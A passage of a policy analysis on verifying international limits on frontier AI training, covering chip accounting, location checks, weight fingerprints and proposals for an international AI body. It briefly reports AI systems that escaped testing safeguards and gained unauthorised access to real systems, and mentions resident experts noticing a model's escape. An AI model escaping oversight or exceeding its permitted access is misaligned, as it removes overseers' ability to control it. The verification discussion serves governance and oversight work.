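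This works only if the records are complete. Smuggled chips would not be recorded under the right country, and a state that made its own chips would have to admit inspectors to its factories. Export controls can help by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to take part.

Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel no faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. Several servers in different places can narrow down its location.

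Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key. If a state extracted the key, it could have another device near the server answer while the chip was elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect this method to need better chip security. It would also need new chips, or an extra processor attached to existing ones.

### What the chips have been doing

Inspectors could check a known data centre by accounting for its chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). The operator would record every job. Inspectors would check a sample of the records and confirm that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run.

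The operator must not be able to rewrite its records later. To prevent this, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes installing network taps, which capture the data passing between chips. The operator commits to the records in advance, for example by giving inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each one. A fingerprint is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record. Inspectors then choose records at random and analyse them on computers with no outside connection, so that secrets cannot leak.

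To check a record, inspectors can repeat part of the job in a data centre that both sides trust. If the operator recorded a training run as answers to customers' questions, the repeat should produce different data. If 2 percent of the records are false, repeating 200 random ones has a 98 percent chance of catching at least one:

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98

The same 200 repeats are enough whether there are ten thousand records or ten million. But a repeat may not exactly match even an accurate record, because chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this.

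Repeating recorded jobs cannot reveal a job that the operator never recorded. Power meters and other sensors could help by showing how hard the chips were working in total, but a state might still hide work by claiming that its chips had run inefficiently. For example, if it declared that a job ran at 30 percent of peak speed when it ran at 50 percent, it could use two-fifths of the declared time for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues list estimating the efficiency and power use of an honest job among the unsolved research problems.

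Inspectors might instead make a data centre unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could still carry text, since 100,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes per token require only 0.4 megabytes a second. In a large training run, however, groups of chips have to exchange updates for all the model's parameters. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, one full exchange is 800 gigabytes, which would take more than nine days at 1 megabyte a second.

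With slow links, inspectors do not need to see any code, though they do need to visit the site and monitor the cables. Developers could get around the speed limit by compressing the updates or exchanging them less often, so the limit might have to become stricter over time. Slow links would also hinder legitimate training, so this method suits data centres that a state says it uses only to run finished models.

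### Is the tested model the one in use?

A state could give inspectors a harmless model to test while using a more dangerous one. Inspectors could detect this by comparing fingerprints of the weights and code of the two models, which would not match if even one parameter had been changed. Some Nvidia chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, in which only code that both sides have approved can run. The chip would take the fingerprint there during the test, and again when the model was in use.

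The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights. Inspectors can protect secrets further with privacy-preserving computation, which Lawfare explains. The model's owner runs an agreed test on private data, and the other side sees only the result and proof that the owner ran the right code on the right data. One such technique is the zero-knowledge proof, which *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats as a backup to use once the technology matures.

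Matching fingerprints would still leave some problems. Companies update their models often, and each update would need another test unless the treaty exempted small changes. The same weights can become more capable when a developer connects them to new tools, so inspectors would have to check the surrounding software too. Above all, a copy might be running at an unknown location. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside one data centre under strong security and monitoring that data centre closely.

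### How ready are these methods?

These methods fall roughly into the three approaches that Shih and colleagues distinguish, which are oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections and interviews are oversight. Repeating a job is closer to proof, because inspectors reproduce the result instead of relying on someone's word. Network taps, meters and secure chips are infrastructure.

| Method | Closest approach | Readiness |
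|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Oversight | Ready, if states allow access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Oversight | Ready, but of uncertain effectiveness |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Infrastructure | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Chips that report their location | Infrastructure | Needs better protection of secret keys |
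| Network taps and similar devices | Infrastructure | Simpler versions could fit existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Infrastructure | Needs research on how to interpret the readings |
| Repeating samples of declared jobs | Proof | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Fingerprints taken in a protected part of a chip | Infrastructure | Simple versions are close, but may not withstand a state |
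| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proof | Too immature to rely on yet |

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of a tamper-proof device for existing chips in under two years. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed suitable network taps as an open challenge and asked for pilot programmes and attempts to defeat the proposed methods. Shih and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that practical arrangements would need further research and testing.

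Some groups are now building verification tools. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes work on several kinds, including one that would confirm that a model in use had passed particular tests. The developers want companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim. A tool that works in a friendly trial may still fail against an intelligence service, so the most useful trials would have one team try to cheat while another tried to catch it.

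Governments can start before every method is ready. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly once there is enough political will. The EU could start such a system by asking a European developer or cloud company to host the first trials.

### Safety teams inside laboratories

Hungary has proposed a more direct way to check what companies say. Its informal discussion paper of October 2026 suggests a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts, who could join companies' work during the development and testing of their most advanced models. According to Bede's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), the experts would assess risks and could slow or stop a project if necessary. Science and technology minister Zoltán Tanács argued on 1 December that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough. Martino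 Lena notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. Only days earlier, Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute before release. This supports Tanács's argument, because it shows that a company can keep testers out when access is voluntary.

Resident experts would go well beyond the AI Office's current review of documents and models. They could watch tests as they happened, read training logs, and talk to engineers. They might notice a model's escape before the company did, and they could see models the company never planned to release.

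The EU would have to change the law to make companies accept on-site inspectors, because the Act provides no right of entry for supervising models and largely excludes work done before release. Even a new law would give inspectors a right of entry only inside the EU. They could work at Mistral's offices in Paris, but they would need American consent to work at OpenAI's in San Francisco.

Giving the experts the power to stop a project might also lead engineers to hide problems from them. An expert who had helped design a safety test might be reluctant to criticise it later. It would be better to let the experts observe and report, have someone outside the laboratory decide whether to stop a project, and rotate the experts regularly. Staffing would be hard too, because placing three experts in each of ten laboratories would take 30 people, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff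 in July.

Resident teams would be a useful step towards inspection under a treaty, especially if they included people from rival countries. But they would mainly show what happened at known laboratories. They would not see a training run at an undeclared site, and might miss one that their host company carried out in a distant data centre.

### A state declares that it stayed below the limit

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^27 FLOP, and a state declares that none took place on its territory last year. The state has the 500,000 known chips in the earlier inventory, and another 10,000 are missing. If all the chips are Nvidia H100s working at half their peak speed, the known ones could perform about 7.8 × 10^27 operations in a year, enough for seven banned runs.

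With EU-style powers alone, inspectors could collect documents on every declared model, compare the figures for compute, time and energy, and test the released models. They could catch careless contradictions, and a whistleblower might come forward. But the figures would all come from the developers or their government. A secret model would not appear in any document, and inspectors would not know how many chips the state had or how they had been used.

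Harack and colleagues describe the burden of proof for negative claims as asymmetric. The state could prove that a run took place by producing the model and its logs, but to show that no run took place, it has to account for nearly everything its chips did. The table shows how many operations could still have gone into a secret run if sampling and sensors let inspectors account for 95 percent of the work done by the known chips.

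| Evidence | Known chips | Missing chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-style documents and tests | 7.8 × 10^27 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Documents, tests and a chip inventory | 7.8 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 8.0 × 10^27 |
| All of these and accounting for 95% of chip-hours | 3.9 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 5.5 × 10^26 |

With all the evidence, the total is a little over half the limit of 10^27 FLOP, and even a single run that used every unexplained operation would have stayed below the limit. Inspectors could therefore accept the declaration, provided the factory records were complete and the run had not started the year before. To reach this conclusion, they would need to account for at least about 90 percent of the known chips' work.

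The same checks could not support a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because the missing chips alone could exceed it. They would also be too weak for a state with ten times as many chips. If the percentages stayed the same, it would have 5.5 × 10^27 unexplained operations, enough for five forbidden runs. The state would struggle to combine small gaps at many data centres into one run, and slow links between the centres would make this harder. But the largest AI powers would still need more accurate accounting than smaller ones, and they are also best able to evade it.

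*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much they depend on the suspected state's cooperation or on rules for advanced hardware. If the state refused to let inspectors in, other governments would have to rely mostly on what the paper calls national technical means, such as satellites and other intelligence. These might reveal a large undeclared data centre, but they would rarely show how many operations had gone into a particular model.

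## What kind of international body could use these powers, and which governments would accept it?

An international AI body could regulate companies directly, as the Commission does in Europe. It could instead audit the national authorities that regulate them, help those authorities work together, or send inspectors to check states. The closer the body's powers are to the EU's, the more authority governments must give up to create it. Under the proposals governments made in the autumn of 2026, they would give up very little.

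### A central regulator

A central regulator would do worldwide what the Commission does in Europe, and could use every power in Chapter V. It could write directly to a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou, test its models, order changes and collect fines.

Each member would have to make the regulator's decisions binding on its own companies and have its courts enforce them. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve such a treaty, and Congress would probably also have to pass a law making the regulator's orders enforceable in American courts.

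The International Seabed Authority, a global body, already supervises companies directly. It signs contracts with companies that want to explore for minerals outside national waters, and it can fine them or suspend their contracts. States could accept this fairly easily because none of them owned those minerals, whereas AI laboratories are on national territory.

The seabed regime also shows how a central regulator can fail when a country stays out. The United States never joined, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under American law for mining the international seabed. A country outside an AI treaty could similarly tell its developers to ignore the regulator.

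### Jurisdictional certification

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would leave the supervision of companies to governments. The organization would set minimum standards for regulating AI, audit whether each state had adopted and enforced them, and certify states rather than individual companies or models.

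Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to sell those states specialised chips. The organization could make both restrictions a condition of certification, so a member that violated either one could lose its own certificate.

This scheme, known as jurisdictional certification, borrows from three existing regimes. In aviation, a UN agency sets safety standards and audits national aviation authorities, but it cannot ground an aircraft, so governments impose the penalties. When the US aviation regulator decided in 2021 that Mexico's authority fell short of the international standards, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the regulator restored Mexico's rating in 2023.

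In shipping, the country where a ship is registered must certify that it meets international rules. Other countries can inspect the ship when it enters their ports and detain it if it is unsafe. They need this power because many owners register their ships in countries with light supervision. The AI equivalent of a port inspection would be testing a foreign model before admitting it to the market, a natural job for the AI Office.

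The anti-money-laundering regime relies on publicity. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of about 40 members, examines whether countries have the right laws and whether those laws work. It publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks elsewhere tend to check payments to and from those countries more closely. Türkiye was on the list from 2021 to 2024 and left it after tightening its controls.

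An AI certification body would need few of the Commission's powers, because its auditors would visit ministries and regulators instead of data centres. Companies' secrets would mostly stay with national regulators, which should make governments more willing to consent. The body could still use much of Chapter V as its standard for judging national laws.

If auditors graded laws and results separately, as the FATF does, the EU would probably score well on its laws. Its results would be harder to grade, because the Commission has only begun to enforce those laws. The United States might score worse on its laws and better on its results. It has few binding federal duties for frontier developers, but in June it took only hours to cut off foreigners' access to two models.

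The scheme could fail if members were unwilling to punish an important state. In 2016 the FATF's evaluators gave the United States their lowest grade for its rules on identifying companies' true owners, but the FATF never put it on the grey list. Members of an AI body would have a similar reason to be lenient. Suppose they buy €40 billion of American AI services a year, and replacements would cost 25 percent more. Decertifying the United States would then cost them €10 billion a year, even without American retaliation.

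The import ban would also be hard to apply, because customs officers can't see whether an engineer used an uncertified country's model to design a car. *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a sanction that is easier to enforce, which would bar states without a certified system of frontier regulation from importing advanced chips. This would put strong pressure on countries that buy all their chips abroad, less on China, which makes some of its own, and very little on the United States.

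The certification proposal covers only civilian AI, so a state could earn a certificate for supervising its companies well while its army secretly trained a dangerous model.

### A coordinating board

The G20, a forum of the largest economies, created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 after the global financial crisis. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from about two dozen jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the EU. They agree on standards by consensus and review each other's progress, but the board's decisions are not legally binding.

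Even without binding powers, the board can influence regulators. Each year it publishes a list of about 30 banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system, and national regulators require those banks to hold more capital. An AI board could similarly list the models that pose systemic risk, perhaps using the EU's criteria, and leave each regulator to impose the extra duties.

The AI Office would use its own powers to demand documents or access to a model, and would share what it learned with the other regulators. The board itself could not make these demands. Sharing the information among regulators would fit EU law better than sending it to a new international organisation, because Article 78 already provides for sharing with foreign regulators.

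A coordinating board is the easiest of these bodies to create, because governments can start one without a treaty. But it can only punish members by embarrassing them, and it fails when they agree on a standard and then don't apply it. In its 2026 statement on the G20's plan to improve cross-border payments, *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary*, the Financial Stability Board acknowledged that meaningful progress would depend on "effective jurisdictional implementation".

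Members may also wait for each other to act. In January 2025, British regulators delayed applying new international rules on bank capital until 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. Governments would be at least as tempted to wait on AI rules, because each fears falling behind.

### An inspectorate

An inspectorate would check states themselves, including their military data centres if the treaty covered them. It could use the EU's notification forms, documentation formats and testing methods, but it would have access only to sites where states had agreed to it. It would report a breach to the treaty's members, who would decide what to do. It would fail if a state shut inspectors out or successfully hid a training run from them.

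*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), an article on the Russian news site Lenta.ru, quotes a stronger objection from Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy. He considers an IAEA for AI unlikely because verification is "practically impossible" from a technical point of view. AI spreads quickly, has many users, often serves both civilian and military purposes, and may involve secret work at the frontier.

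Kozyulin's argument is convincing for a treaty that tried to control every use of AI, but weaker for one that set a high limit on training compute, because a state would struggle to hide the chips it needed to exceed that limit. Inspectors would still need access that no major power has yet offered.

Some proposals combine an inspectorate with national regulators. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier treaty ideas and recommends strict oversight of development above a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, information security and company governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The network would use testing staff that governments already employ, but each government would have to trust a rival country's institute to pause that country's leading company.

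The table compares the four kinds of body.

| Body | EU powers it could use | Who must consent | Sanction | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central regulator | All of them | Every member, which must make the decisions binding on its companies | Fines, orders and removal from members' markets | The states with the leading developers refuse to join |
| Certification body | Chapter V as a standard for national laws | Each state that wants a certificate | Members restrict trade with uncertified states | Members make exceptions for important states |
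| Coordinating board | None directly, though it can share the AI Office's methods and findings | Participating governments, without a treaty | Peer pressure | Members agree on standards but do not apply them |
| Inspectorate | Notification, document formats and model tests | Every state that inspectors visit | A report to members, which can respond together | A state refuses access or hides a site |

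### The September call

On 21 September 2026, Finland's President Alexander Stubb and Norway's Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched an international appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It refers to AI systems that had recently escaped testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Stubb and Støre ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.

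The leaders also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. The request commits nobody to creating the institution. It also doesn't specify whether the institution would verify the conduct of companies, regulators or states, or whether its own staff would do the checking. The institution could therefore be a certification body, a board with some testing staff or an inspectorate.

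At its launch, 22 leaders had signed, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They came from 20 countries and the European Commission:

- Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Germany
- Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova and the Netherlands
- Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

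*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists 21 signatory countries a day later. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The appeal remained open to other leaders.

In October, around 400 researchers went further and called for an international body that could enforce safety standards for AI systems (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). Enforcement would require at least a power to restrict trade or an agreement by states to carry out the body's decisions, and the September call mentions neither.

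### Canada's Technology Stability Board

In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney favoured modelling a global "technology stability" body on the Financial Stability Board, according to The Canadian Press's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The consultancy Eurasia Group had already proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" on the same model, along with a scientific panel on AI like the UN's climate panel.

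AI minister Evan Solomon discussed the board with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. He said it would evaluate AI models before their release, The Canadian Press reported. This would go well beyond the role of the Financial Stability Board, which does not examine individual banks for their regulators. To test models, the new board would need technical staff, secure computers and a way to obtain unreleased models from companies.

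The AI Office could supply some of that access. It could obtain access to a model under Article 92 and appoint experts from other members' testing institutes to help evaluate it. The board would then benefit from the EU's legal powers without having any of its own. But the evaluation would have to serve the AI Act's purposes, and the Commission could not easily demand access to a model that its developer had no plans to sell in Europe.

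Solomon has been less clear about Canada's role. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that when he was asked in September whether the country was taking the lead internationally, he turned to domestic matters. He sounded more urgent by 3 December, when *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that Canada wanted something set up very quickly. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* reports that both Carney and Solomon have promoted the board abroad.

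According to Uuk, the think tanks that wrote to EU leaders in November asked them to support Canada's board. They also want the AI Act fully enforced, so they evidently see the board as an addition to the EU regime.

### The Paris call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of governments, companies and researchers on 9 November. They agreed on a text committing them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards, a public repository of evaluation tools and results, and faster warnings about serious incidents.

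The published versions differ on verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for immediate results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits "verification" from the same sentence. Ottawa may have posted an earlier draft. The difference has little practical effect, because neither version explains who would verify what.

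The list of signatories also changed. Canada's copy names the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Both copies name Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Canada's also names the Japanese company Sakana AI.

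Developers that signed promised to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, stages that the AI Act largely leaves out. They also agreed to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A company could therefore still decide which evaluators to admit and what to show them.

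Under the Paris call, "competent national authorities" set safety standards and oversee compliance. Governments agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help. The arrangement is therefore closest to a coordinating board, though the call creates no organisation. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports the French group CeSIA's complaint that the call lacks enforcement power, and also notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

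### Britain's Manchester Compact

After the Paris meeting, Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20, whose presidency it will hold in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that he would seek a "Manchester Compact". In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office says the compact's subjects include independent checks, human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial use.

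The compact is still a plan with no signatories. "Independent checks" could mean checks by auditors hired by companies, by national institutes, or by foreign inspectors. Britain has some support for its diplomacy. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) commits the two countries to closer cooperation on AI security and international governance.

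The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover most frontier developers. But it works by consensus, so either government could insist on weaker language. Burnham would probably find it easier to get agreement on a shared format for incident reports than on a right for outsiders to inspect data centres.

| Proposal | What it offers on verification | Support | Closest design |
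|---|---|---|---|
| September call | A possible institution that can "enable verification" | 20 countries at launch, plus the Commission | Certification body, board or inspectorate |
| Technology Stability Board | Evaluation of models before release | Promoted by Canada | Coordinating board with added testing |
| Paris call | The word "verification" in some copies, but no method | Nine governments and at least nine companies | Coordinating board |
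| Manchester Compact | Independent checks, not yet defined | Proposed by Britain | Undecided |

### The United States

President Trump rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, The Canadian Press reported. The United States almost certainly won't accept a central regulator while he is president, and probably won't accept an inspectorate either.

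The administration has instead negotiated with domestic companies. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

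Unlike the Commission's testers, an auditor under the accord works for the company and so has a reason not to upset it. The audits could still give other governments useful evidence if those governments could read the reports and check the auditors' independence.

Washington may object less to a board than to a regulator. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, although the United States did not sign the declaration. His department already belongs to the Financial Stability Board, so he is familiar with a body where the United States discusses standards without giving up authority. His participation in one meeting is weak evidence that the administration would join a similar body for AI.

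### China

China signed neither the September call at its launch nor the Paris call, but it has made its own proposals. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supports work through the UN and opposes exclusive groups. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. These proposals emphasize development and equal access to AI much more than inspections.

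A certification scheme run by Western governments, with chip restrictions as its main sanction, would look to Beijing much like the American export controls it already opposes. Beijing would be more likely to accept a body whose standards China helped write. China belongs to the aviation, shipping and money-laundering bodies that inspired the certification proposal, and the FATF, the money-laundering body, published an evaluation of China's controls in 2019. So Beijing can accept foreign experts reviewing its regulators, but it might not let them examine its most advanced AI laboratories.

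### The European Union

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the September call. In November the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. EU officials hoped the US midterm elections had made a deal more likely. The Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres.

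Von der Leyen described working with Congress as a chance to discuss global rules, but said it would take time. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and pointed out that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders.

The midterms may help with certification or coordination well before they help with an inspectorate. Congress cannot negotiate a treaty, and Trump remains responsible for foreign policy until January 2029. But Congress can pass domestic laws on frontier AI, which a certification body could later recognise. Trump could veto such a law, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

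### Does anyone propose the AI Act as the model?

Neither the September call nor the Paris call mentions the AI Act. The Paris text includes a promise to build on "existing frameworks" and names several international efforts, including the G7's Hiroshima process and the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Canada has taken the Financial Stability Board as its model. Britain has not presented its compact as an extension of EU law, and even the EU, in Uuk's summary, is pushing for a global pact rather than worldwide adoption of the Act.

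The contents overlap, however. The September call includes independent evaluation and incident reports, both of which Chapter V and the Code of Practice already provide for. Governments that want these measures can borrow the EU's technical work, and it may be wise not to call it European, given Trump's hostility to EU regulation of American companies.

### Would other states accept rules written in Brussels?

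A country outside the EU cannot vote on the AI Act, change its compute threshold, or choose the judges who interpret it. Many governments would refuse to let such rules bind their companies. India, for example, would have little reason to accept a safety regime that it could not amend and that might slow its industry.

Some countries adopt EU law without a vote on it. Norway and Iceland normally adopt the EU's single-market rules because they want full access to that market. More than 200 jurisdictions have also committed to the FATF's standards, although only about 40 members write them. So states will accept rules made by others when exclusion would harm them enough. But they resent it, and the threat of exclusion would not work well on the United States, China or India.

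A better option is to let the new body's members write its rules, using the EU regime only as a first draft. They could keep the method for counting compute and the incident forms, for instance, and leave out copyright, because national laws on it differ and it has little to do with catastrophic risk. Each member would have a vote on later changes.

Judging by the September signatories, this approach could attract support outside Europe. Twelve of the 20 countries are not EU members, including Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Singapore. However, the signatories only requested that an institution be explored and did not commit to accepting its inspectors.

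Many of these countries will want something in return. The September call asks governments not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits and to give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The NPT offered a comparable bargain by promising help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. An AI body could offer testing laboratories, training for regulators and early warnings about dangerous models. Chapter V contains nothing like this because its purpose is to protect the EU's own market and people.

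### What could a body do without the United States and China?

Most of the leading developers are American, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified was in the United States and about 15 percent in China. If those shares are roughly right, an inspection body that neither country joined would reach about 10 percent of this computing power. It would spend much of its time inspecting companies such as Mistral and Cohere, which few people regard as the main source of danger.

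Supporters of starting without the United States and China can point out that international bodies often grow. The FATF began with 16 members in 1989, and France and China did not join the NPT until 1992, more than 20 years after it came into force. But the NPT included the United States and the Soviet Union from the beginning, so a body without the United States and China would be much more like an NPT that had started without either superpower.

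How serious this is depends on what the body does. A board could still share incident reports and test American and Chinese models sold in its members' countries. Its members might agree on common conditions for market access. The Netherlands, home to the chip-machine maker ASML, signed both the September call and the Paris call. The Dutch government could make ASML's exports depend on cooperation with the body, though American and Chinese pressure would make this difficult.

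An inspectorate that enforced a limit on training would do much less good without the United States and China. Its members would limit their own training while the two leading AI powers carried on. Washington and Beijing would learn nothing about each other, so neither would have a new reason to slow down.

Governments could agree on a treaty whose limits apply only after certain countries join. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, for example, must be ratified by 44 named states, including the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified it. The treaty is still not in force, but its members have built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests.

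An AI treaty with a similar clause could pay for inspectors' training and for trials of chip-counting and network taps in willing countries, so that the equipment would be ready if Washington and Beijing decided to join. Until they did, the body would know much less than the nuclear monitors do. A seismic station can detect an explosion in a country that refuses inspections, but most of the evidence of a training run stays inside the data centre.
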